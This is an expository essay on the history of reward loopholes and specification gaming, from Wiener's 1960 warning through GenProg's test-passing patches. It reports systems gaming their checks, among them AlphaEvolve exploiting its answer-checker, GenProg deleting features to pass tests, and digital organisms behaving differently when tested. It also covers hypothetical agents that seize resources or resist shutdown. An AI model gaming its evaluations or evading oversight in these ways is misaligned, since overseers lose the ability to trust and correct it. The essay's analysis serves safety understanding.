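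Calling a loophole creative does not identify its cause, although the researchers with the best examples rarely used the word to avoid looking for one. Thompson held cells fixed one by one while watching an oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell describe measuring the radio's response to a person's hand and tracing the aerial to tracks on the board. Their curiosity about an odd result probably led them to study it more closely than an engineer who only wanted a working oscillator would have.

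In more recent evolutionary systems, a language model rewrites the candidate programs instead of mutating them at random, and how people describe the results depends more on whether they wanted them. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve as a tool for scientific discovery, citing examples such as a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49. Later that year Terence Tao and three other researchers, who had tried the system on dozens of mathematical problems, reported that it also exploited weaknesses in the code that checked its answers, which they called cheating.

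## The view that loopholes are a general problem

Most practitioners who explained a loophole discussed only one particular formula, set of rules or simulator. A few people argued that loopholes would appear whenever a capable machine pursued an imperfectly stated goal, and would become dangerous once nobody could stop the machine in time. Practitioners could easily find this argument. Norbert Wiener published it in *Science* in 1960, Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal four months later, and by 2010 the standard AI textbook contained a version of it.

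### Wiener's argument

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built. But understanding takes time, and a machine may finish its task before its operators understand how it works. This requires the machine to be faster than its operators, but not more intelligent.

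Wiener's main evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board with experience. He said that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers, and that their opponents found them original. The programmer had chosen the features but no longer fully controlled how the program used them.

Wiener did not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

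1. A machine pursues the purpose that people have put into it, whatever else they may want.
2. People often state that purpose incompletely.
3. A machine that learns can pursue the purpose by strategies that its designers did not foresee.
4. The machine acts so fast, or so irrevocably, that people lack the information to stop it in time.

He concluded that people who use such a machine must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

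An incomplete statement of a machine's purpose is enough to produce a loophole. The loophole is hard to find in advance because the machine may use strategies nobody foresaw, and the machine's speed makes it hard to correct afterwards. If people could watch the machine and stop it whenever they liked, they could start with a poor statement of the purpose and improve it, as Sims did when his creatures fell over.

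Wiener did not think an off switch would be enough, because people also have to know when to use it. He compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they do not feel their body's position. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. To use invented figures, if the factory makes a million unsold bottles a month at 5 cents each, a six-month delay costs $300,000. A factory ten times as fast would lose $3 million over the same delay, so its owner would need the sales figures ten times sooner to keep the loss to $300,000.

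His military example is closer to the loopholes that practitioners later encountered. A machine could not learn to fight a push-button war from real ones, so its programmers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. It would exploit a faulty measure inside a simulation, as Sims's creatures did 34 years later.

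Wiener writes that people should expect "disastrous results" when they work with an agency essentially foreign to them. In the next sentence, he writes that the results will be "unsatisfactory" if people communicate the purpose incompletely. His premises support only the weaker word, because a disaster also requires that the machine control something important, as the war machine would.

The checkers program supports only the premise about unforeseen strategies. Samuel wanted it to win and it did, so it is not an example of a wrong purpose. Wiener came closer to one when he mentioned that the programs were clumsy in the endgame. They used the same strategy throughout, although moving into position matters more than direct attack once few pieces remain. But he treated this as a gap in their skill. He did not mention a better example in Samuel's 1959 paper, a constant score that satisfied Samuel's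 learning criterion perfectly but was useless for choosing moves.

### Samuel's refutation

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of Samuel's reply to Wiener, who had illustrated his warning with stories about magic, including one from the *Arabian Nights* about a genie. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it does not work by magic or have a will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

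Samuel's reply is a good answer to one part of Wiener's article, the comparison of machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and he imagined clever Greek slaves dominating their Roman masters. The comparison works only if a machine, like a slave, has wishes of its own. Samuel, who knew better than almost anyone what was inside a learning program, denied that machines have any.

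But the bottle factory can bankrupt its owner without having a will. It makes as many bottles as it can because somebody asked for maximum productivity, so everything that comes out has indeed been put in. Samuel's words "as specified in advance" refer to what the programmer specified, which may not be what the programmer wanted. He therefore agreed with Wiener that a machine pursues the purpose people give it. Even if machines have no wills, people's instructions can still be incomplete, and people can still have too little time to intervene.

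Wiener and Samuel disagreed most directly about strategies that nobody had foreseen. Wiener called Samuel's checkers program original, but Samuel said its moves followed from rules he had written. Both could be right, because a programmer can write instructions without knowing what they will lead to. By Samuel's standard, the towers that fell over in Sims's program followed entirely from the gravity, rigid blocks and score for speed that Sims had put in.

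The saying that Samuel defended resembles Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing (1950) had already answered a version of this objection, that machines can never take us by surprise. He replied that they often surprised him, largely because he calculated hastily or too little. He thought people denied that machines could surprise us because they assumed that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

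Turing expected his critics to say that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises, and Samuel would probably have agreed with them. Wiener's argument applies either way, because programmers cannot forbid a strategy in advance if they do not foresee it, even if it follows entirely from their own instructions.

### Samuel's later view

Other computer scientists also placed the responsibility on people. In an article printed with *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine interview with Wiener, Robert Fano compared a computer to a knife, which can be dangerous when used irresponsibly but is not itself at fault. The comparison fits deliberate misuse better than it fits Wiener's factory, where the owner means no harm and the machines keep working unattended.

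In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He held the same view nearly two decades later, when he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. Twenty years without a disaster is fair evidence against a prediction that one would come soon. It is weaker evidence against a warning about machines that learn for themselves and control something important too quickly for people to intervene, since few if any such machines existed in 1981.

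In the 1981 piece, Samuel comments on a paper that Wiener wrote in 1952, when he was much less worried about machines. Samuel quotes him as saying that their dangers were not those of an independent will but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That phrase arguably describes a reward loophole better than anything in Wiener's comparison with slaves, and Samuel could have accepted it. Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Samuel pointed out that this belief had proved very wrong, since engineers were by then promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip, but he did not think the extra power made Wiener's later fears any more reasonable.

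### The end of the textbook

Russell and Norvig warned about the vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt near the beginning of the first edition of their textbook (1995). In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the textbook's final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

In the 2003 second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig included a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*. They listed six risks: loss of jobs, too much or too little leisure, loss of the sense of being unique, loss of privacy, loss of accountability, and the end of the human race. They wrote that if AI was likely to do more harm than good, people in the field would have a moral responsibility to redirect their research.

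The third edition, of 2010, gave the end of the human race three and a half pages, and each of the other risks only a paragraph or two. Two online pieces quote the passage at length: *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, and MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI. Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system poses a bigger risk than ordinary software, and discussed three possible sources of risk:

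- The system may be wrong about the state of the world. For example, a missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack.
- People may give it the wrong utility function, the formula that tells it how desirable each outcome is.
- Its learning may turn it into a system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

Their example of a wrong utility function is an agent told to minimise human suffering, added up over time. People will find a way to suffer even in paradise, so the agent's best decision is to kill everyone as soon as possible. To see why, suppose that each person in paradise suffers 1 unit a year, killing everyone causes 50 units a person, the population would otherwise stay constant, and the discount factor is 0.99 a year. Paradise then costs

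1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

units for each place in the population, while extinction costs 50. Waiting a year before killing everyone costs 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the agent should not wait.

The suffering example is in the same book as the vacuum-cleaner warning, but it refers readers to Chapter 17, for the additive reward function, and not to the vacuum cleaner in Chapter 2. Chapter 2 solves the vacuum cleaner's problem by scoring a state of the world, the clean floor, instead of the agent's behaviour. Suffering is also a state of the world, so the murderous agent's measure follows the textbook's rule and still leaves a loophole.

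Russell and Norvig considered learning the most serious of the three sources of risk and gave it more space. Much of their discussion reports other people's ideas, such as I. J. Good's 1965 warning that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". They also argued that a fixed utility function would be unsafe, because circumstances and people's values change. For example, a powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an agent that revised its own utility function might learn that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people.

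Russell and Norvig also mentioned Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The program would have the goal its designers intended, but as with the 20-metre lens, missing constraints would lead to the harm. They concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

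According to MIRI, 1,200 universities used the textbook, so many students and teachers owned a copy. Fewer may have read the argument, which came in the 26th of its 27 chapters. Russell recalls that around 2010 the people who took the possibility seriously were mostly outside mainstream AI research. By 2013, when he had been publishing the vacuum-cleaner example for 18 years, he was convinced that the possibility belonged in the mainstream. That year he organised a panel on the effects of AI at one of the field's main conferences.

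### Giving up the known objective

The fourth edition (2020) raised the problem in its introduction. Russell and Norvig call the approach of giving a machine a fully specified objective the "standard model", and they now think it is probably the wrong model in the long run. It suits chess, which comes with an objective, but not driving. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, so somebody has to weigh progress against the risk of injury and decide how much the car may annoy other drivers or jolt its passengers.

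Even winning at chess is a dangerous objective for a machine that can act beyond the board. Such a machine might blackmail its opponent or take over extra computing power, which Russell and Norvig argue would be a logical result of making victory its sole objective. In 1997, an evolved tic-tac-toe player won games by crashing its opponents' programs.

They propose building machines that pursue people's objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has reason to ask permission, learn from people's choices and accept correction. One result in the book is that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

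Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner knows what the action is worth, the owner will allow it in the good case and switch the robot off in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot should wait. It would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain the action was worth 10, or if the action were worth either 5 or 10. Waiting helps only if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

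The benefit also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better to act.

This goes further than the vacuum-cleaner advice to find a better measure, because designers would no longer give the machine a final measure at all. However, Russell and Norvig admit that nearly all the technical material in the book still assumes the standard model, since nearly all research to date had done so. They also list two difficulties with their proposal: people's choices reveal their preferences only indirectly, and those preferences may be inconsistent.

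In the same edition, Russell and Norvig quote Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, but they omit his explanation that people could not interfere because the machine's action would be too fast and irrevocable. They are concerned instead with machines more intelligent than people. They also accept Samuel's main point, writing that people design AI systems, so any system that took control would do so because of "a design failure". Samuel had made this point to reassure people, but Russell and Norvig use it to argue for a different design.

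### How much was evidence

Before 2015, these authors argued mostly from principle. The bottle factory, the war machine, the suffering-minimiser and the theorem-prover were all hypothetical. The argument still had force because several of its premises were well supported. An optimiser pursues the goal it is given almost by definition, and Samuel's program had shown that a learner could surprise its designer. In 1960 Wiener had little more than stories as evidence that people state their goals badly. By 2010 Sims and others had published real examples, which would have supported the suffering-minimiser example better than another thought experiment.

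The premise with the least support was that people would be unable to intervene. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that for most of the field's history, researchers developed AI in the laboratory or in simulators, where they could "reset the system, fix the objective, and try again". Russell and Norvig expected this to stop working as more capable systems entered the real world, and expected more intelligent systems to do more damage. Sims's towers are not evidence for either prediction. A practitioner who had just corrected a fitness function and started another run could accept the rest of Wiener's argument and still reasonably think it did not yet apply.

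Russell later gave an example from outside the laboratory: social media algorithms that choose what to show people in order to maximise clicks. The obvious method is to show users what they like, but an algorithm can also get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable. This would be a reward loophole affecting billions of people, and the changes to them could not easily be reversed. But he infers much of this from what the algorithms maximise. He also counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Testing that much larger claim would require evidence about how and why users' opinions changed.

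## Were loopholes rare? What was published and what was only told

Sims's towers, the 20-metre lens and the circuit that picked up radio signals may have been a few memorable accidents among thousands of experiments that went as planned. Or a capable search may usually exploit an imperfect measure, and these are just the cases that somebody wrote down. Practitioners had a saying that an evolutionary algorithm will find any bug in its fitness function, which fits the second explanation, but nobody had measured how often it was true.

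How common loopholes were affects how plausible each explanation of them is. It makes sense to blame each loophole on a particular person's mistake if one project in a thousand runs into one. If half of all projects do, careful people must be making the mistake too, and the general problem that Wiener and Russell described becomes harder to dismiss.

The pre-2015 record alone is not enough to show whether loopholes were rare, because researchers mostly told each other about them and published little. But GenProg's developers released the results of their program-repair system, which had deleted its target files, and another team counted how many of the repairs were genuine.

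### Why the stories stayed in the laboratory

Lehman and colleagues write that most of these stories had spread only by word of mouth, "providing laughs and discussion in research groups", at conferences and as light relief in talks. They say such surprises were common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". That is an exaggeration, since Bird and Layzell devoted a whole paper to their radio. More often, though, researchers gave a loophole a sentence or two, as with Sims's towers, or a footnote, as with Samuel's constant score.

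They give three main reasons:

- Surprise is a subjective experience, and many researchers think it has no place in a scientific paper.
- The surprising event often had nothing to do with the research question, or got in the way of answering it.
- Papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if nobody had run any others, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this.

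The third habit does the most to hide how often loopholes occurred. Suppose a team evolves walking robots 40 times. In the first 30 runs, the robots exploit one fault after another, and the team fixes each one. The last ten runs produce robots that walk. The team reports only those ten, as ten successes in ten runs, although three quarters of all runs ended in a loophole. The team has not lied about the walking robots, but readers will underestimate how common loopholes were.

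Chance also affected which surprises were reported. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that had kept a costly gene for cooperation when most populations had lost it. He found that the gene overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, and thought this was probably an uninteresting quirk of the program. When he presented it at a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. This was a discovery, not a loophole, but a student who found a loophole would have had even less reason to report it.

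### Ninety submissions

The anecdote collection began as a suggestion at a Michigan State University laboratory more than a decade before it appeared. The organisers eventually sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 anecdotes, representing the work of over 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Lehman and colleagues released a preprint in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts come from people involved in the work.

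The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four categories. Two of these, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, are mostly loopholes. The other two cover legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected and results that resembled something in nature.

Counting each researcher's story separately gives about eight anecdotes in each category. Yet Lehman and colleagues judge that misspecified fitness is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". If they are right, the proportions in the collection reflect the organisers' choices rather than how often each kind of surprise happened. Many of the people best placed to know put their names to this judgement, but it rests on long experience rather than a count.

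The collection shows that loopholes occurred in different laboratories over more than 20 years, in work on robots, lenses, software and video games. Many of the people who encountered them were experts. One well-documented case would be enough to show that loopholes can happen, and the collection has more than a dozen.

It cannot show how often they happened, because it has no denominator. The number of loophole stories that reach a collection is roughly

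N × p × q

where N is the number of projects, p is the share that ran into a loophole and q is the share of those whose story somebody submitted. Suppose 4,000 projects produced 40 such stories, so p × q is 1%. Loopholes might then have affected 2% of projects, with half of the affected researchers writing in, or 50% of projects, with one in 50 writing in. The same 40 stories fit both possibilities, and nobody knows N either.

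The selection also distorts the sample in both directions. The organisers wanted to persuade biologists that digital evolution is creative, and a call for surprising stories attracts dramatic ones. But researchers who expect a loophole and close it in advance have no surprise to report. Macinnes and Di Paolo, for example, let their Lego robots settle before scoring them, so they had no story about robots that fell over. Researchers who never noticed a loophole could not have submitted a story about it. Lehman and colleagues also expect that people have already forgotten many other stories as researchers retire.

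A suspicious result can turn out to be sound. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on a standard problem about forwarding signals, and evolution produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected that evolution had exploited a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested a solution on every possible case. It was correct in all of them, and it needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the program evaluated them.

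For a few experiments from before 2015, the total number of runs is known. All five runs of the Laval team's first algorithm produced the giant lens, while half of Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators. But these experiments became well known partly because of their loopholes, so their loophole rates are probably higher than normal. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, but note that this would still rely on self-reports.

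### The tanks and the weather

Stories that travel by word of mouth also change. A famous one is about a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. The US Army supposedly had researchers train one to spot tanks hidden among trees. It classified their photographs perfectly, including some it had not seen in training, but did no better than chance on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

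*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions printed since 1992. They disagree about almost everything:

| Year | What the photographs showed | What the network had really learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Tanks meant sunshine |
| 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Tanks meant cloud |
| 2000 | Soviet and American tanks | Soviet tanks meant sunshine |
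| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Whether there were clouds |
| 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun or a grey winter |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | One roll of film was darker |
| 2012 | A range with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows |

One person even remembers hearing it in 1984 about pigeons.

No version of the tank story leads back to the original research. People who tell it cite another recent account or admit that it may not be true, and some retellings leave out earlier doubts. In a 1992 article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus told it in almost the same words in a book that year, but left out "legend". Jeff Kaufman, who pointed this out, thought he had found the original study while writing *Detecting Tanks*, but ruled it out because the story was already in print by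 1992.

The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks. At the talk, he said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

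Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report on the project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, which would have made Fredkin's explanation unlikely. The essay suggests that people repeated his question until they were stating it as fact, while the researchers could not publish the results that might have answered it.

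That reconstruction is a guess, and a failed search cannot prove that no network ever made this mistake. But the versions contradict each other so much that most of them must be wrong. The story still has an entry, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", in the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures. *Report 422*, filed under that entry, is the essay that argues the story probably never happened. An estimate of how often such failures occur would therefore include this one if it were based on counting entries.

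A newer story changed quickly in the retelling. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot the fault. By 2017, a writer was describing it as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing. The original paper was published, so anyone can check the later account against it.

The anecdote collection is much better evidence than the tank story, because its accounts come from people who took part. Its organisers tried to check the facts, but it still reports the lens's 23% improvement as a factor of two and Feldt's runway as an aircraft carrier. These changes don't cast doubt on the loopholes themselves.

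### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg repairs a faulty program by evolving changes to it until it passes a set of tests. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes the version behind GenProg's best-known result. Each candidate is a patch, a list of edits to the program. An edit deletes a statement, inserts one copied from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces one statement with another. The fitness function counts the tests the edited program passes, giving double weight to those the original program failed. To save time, GenProg uses only a tenth of the tests the original passed, and runs the full set on the most promising candidates.

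The team tried GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. For each defect, the team ran ten searches, each with 40 candidates and at most ten generations. GenProg found a patch that passed every test for 55 of the defects. The computing cost $403 in total, or $7.32 per successful repair.

By then its developers already had several stories about what could go wrong. Weimer (2013) presented them in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk at a conference on search-based software engineering, in a section his outline called "the fun part". They included the sorting program that always returned an empty list, the deleted answer file and the programs that slept forever.

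Weimer had other examples that are not in the 2020 collection. One of GenProg's early targets was a small web server with a security hole in the feature that lets users send data to a site. None of the server's five ordinary tests used that feature, so GenProg removed it. Other candidate programs shut down the program that had started them, or used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg itself. Some emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which rented them the computers, warned the developers that they looked like spammers.

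Weimer compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bath and then points out that nobody had mentioned washing. He blamed the tests for most of this, and summed up the problem as

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

so that a good search could not make up for bad tests. He urged people to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass their tests.

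These slides are a rare written record of stories told in a talk before 2015, and the stories match in substance what Lehman and colleagues published later. But the slides don't show whether such cases were occasional or typical. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of GenProg's developers, call GenProg "often successful" when they introduce the same stories.

### Counting the correct repairs

The published patches and tests made it possible to check how many of the patches reported for GenProg, a patch generation system, were correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. GenProg was supposed to accept only plausible patches, but of its 414 reported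 patches, 110 were plausible and five were correct.

The other 304 had passed because the tests did not check the output properly, and all were for two programs. One was php, a programming language whose developers had written their test script in php. GenProg ran the script with the patched version of php, so a patch could interfere with the script testing it. GenProg also checked only the upper eight bits of the status code and accepted the patch if they were zero. A crash is recorded in the lower eight bits, so a patch that crashed php could pass. The other program was libtiff, which handles images. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program reported finishing normally and did not examine the image.

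In a 2013 talk, Weimer told a funny story about PHP patches that always crashed but passed because two pieces of test software disagreed about how to read the status code. Qi and colleagues later found the same kind of fault behind published repairs. The developers may have thought they had already dealt with it, but it was also inflating the published result.

The 110 plausible patches gave the right output on every test, but 104 of them amounted to deleting something or making the program return or exit early. A deletion can pass because often only one test uses the faulty feature, and no other test checks that the rest of the feature still works. One set of patches removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which brought back an old security hole that would let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Another set left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

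Qi and colleagues also examined two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They then built their own, Kali, which could only remove functionality, either by deleting code or by making the program skip it. The counts by defect were:

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
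| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The total number of attempts is known for at least one system, GenProg. Of its 105 attempts, 50 produced nothing, two produced a correct repair, and 53 produced only patches that passed the tests as the team ran them but did not fix the defect. So about half of all attempts, and 96% of the apparent successes, ended in loopholes. RSRepair, which searches at random instead of evolving its patches, had similar trouble, so evolution was not the cause. Any search that tried enough small edits against these tests would probably have found the same deletions.

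The rate for other kinds of work could be very different. GenProg's targets were unusually hard to repair, and their tests were easy to pass without a real repair, because removing a feature takes one edit and correcting it may take many. The tests were written for human developers, who know what a program is for and would not normally delete a feature to fix it. Of the 105 defects, 36 were deliberate changes to what a program did, not bugs. Rinard, the senior member of Qi's team, had worked on a rival repair system, ClearView. But the team produced a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect GenProg patch, so readers need not rely on the team's judgement.

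Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test software, added tests that caught the bad patches and reran GenProg on the defects where its patches had been wrong. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them incorrect. After they added tests for those as well, it found none. One explanation is that GenProg could not build the right patches from its three kinds of edit. Another is that the original program usually failed only one test, so the score could not show whether the search was getting closer to a fix. In either case, GenProg could get high scores on these defects only through loopholes.

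### The developers' side

Le Goues and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they had not inspected all of GenProg's distinct patches by hand, and left a study of patch quality for later. They also said that developers must inspect and validate each patch before using it. They compared GenProg to a scheme that pays strangers to submit fixes, most of which are trivial. They also cited evidence that even incorrect patches can help a developer fix a bug faster. Two patches they described in detail did much the same as the human repairs.

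The GenProg researchers were also not responsible for every weak test, since libtiff's developers had apparently written the scripts that ignored its output. But a published result could still be simplified when repeated, as a spoken story can. The full title of the 2012 paper included the words "Fixing 55 out of 105 Bugs for $8 Each", and Qi and colleagues quote another paper that reports, without the caveats, that GenProg "repaired 55 out of 105 defects".

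The developers later made the problem a research topic. In *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues expanded the 105 defects to 185 and added "more rigorous validation" of all of them. In *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search*, a set of slides about a newer system, Ke, Stolee and colleagues named a "patch quality problem" and asked whether a patch still works on tests that the search did not use. Le Goues co-wrote those slides and also *SOSRepair*, with Afzal, Motwani and colleagues, which acknowledges that automated repair often fixes one function and breaks another.

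In 2019 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, the original GenProg team, gave a talk called *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* at the International Conference on Software Engineering, in a session honouring the most influential paper from the 2009 conference. By the time Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun's *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* appeared, companies such as Facebook and Bloomberg were using repair tools to suggest patches to human developers during debugging, much as the 2012 paper had recommended.

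Nobody can repeat this exercise for most of the earlier work, because the researchers did not publish their discarded runs. Even in 2015, the exercise depended on what others would share. Qi and colleagues wanted to examine PAR, another prominent repair system, but could not get its patches despite repeatedly asking its developers.

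## Did fixing the measure and running again work?

Before 2015, most researchers who met a loophole did what Sims did with his falling towers. They changed the score, the rules or the simulator and started another run. This treats a loophole as an ordinary bug, and it works well under four conditions:

- Somebody can see that the high score comes from an exploit.
- Another run is cheap.
- The repair does not open a new loophole.
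- The loopholes run out before the researcher's patience does.

All four held for Sims. A toppling tower was easy to see on screen, and 100 generations took about three hours. Once the creatures had to settle before scoring began, they evolved several real ways of moving.

The conditions also depend on each other. Suppose the search can reach three loopholes in a measure, and each repair closes one but may open another. If the chance of that is 10%, the researcher needs about 3.3 repairs on average. At 50% the average is six, and at 90% it is 30. Thirty runs take less than four days if each lasts three hours, but two and a half years if each lasts a month.

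### Jumpers, replicators and carbon

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tower's centre of gravity is high even without jumping.

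Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better than before. According to Lehman and colleagues, Krcah discovered why only by watching them. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

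Both measures favoured tall bodies. If a 70 cm pole turns upside down, its foot rises about 70 cm, ten times the height of a 7 cm jump. The tower and the somersault would both have scored low on a measure based on the body's lowest point at each moment, but that is much easier to see after seeing both.

Charles Ofria, at Michigan State University, had to repair his experiment twice. He was studying how digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra, cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could run faster, and so copy themselves sooner, by performing certain tasks. To keep this from affecting his results, Ofria tried to stop their replication rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began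 to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment. They didn't need to understand the test, because the system deleted the fast mutants that replicated quickly during it and left the ones that stopped.

Ofria first changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Removing half of these organisms at the start makes little difference, because the advantage of those that pass compounds. If they leave 1.5 copies for every one that an ordinary organism leaves, then after ten rounds of copying each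 has about 58 times as many descendants as an ordinary organism.

Ofria's second repair worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent, and the system removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer evade the measure by behaving differently in a test, because he now measured their speed in the environment where they normally replicated.

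Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon ended less well. The physicists had hoped to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but they left when a second impossible result followed their first repair. Both faults were easy to see, and nothing suggests that the runs were expensive, so they presumably left because they expected more faults. Two rounds are weak evidence that the faults would never have run out. But the physicists had some reason to expect more, because their model, though well vetted, had probably been tested only on arrangements that a physicist would consider, and the search could propose any arrangement.

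### When one repair was enough

Other loopholes needed only one repair, which tended to remove something that every version of the exploit relied on. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune replaced their strict alternation of food and poison with a shuffled order, which left no pattern to learn. If they had switched to another fixed pattern, such as two of each in turn, the networks might have learned that instead. Sims's settling period removed a tall body's potential energy whatever its shape. Krcah, by contrast, changed which part of the body had to be high but kept rewarding height.

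Fixing a simulator could also close a loophole for good. After the NERO developers worked around the bug that let robots walk up walls, the robots walked around the walls instead. Cheney's team made three changes at once to stop its soft robots from vibrating across the ground, which may have spared it from trying each change separately and finding it insufficient.

These cases can't show how often one repair was enough. They do suggest that researchers have a good chance of preventing all the exploits at once if they can identify what the exploits have in common. If they forbid only the latest exploit, they should expect another. Even a complete repair may not lead to a useful result. Better tests stopped GenProg's bad patches, but it found no good ones to replace them.

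### What stronger optimisers changed

A repair that holds against one search may fail against a better one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by giving the same faulty rewards to reinforcement learners of different strengths. The four simulated tasks were controlling cars in motorway traffic, setting a city's COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

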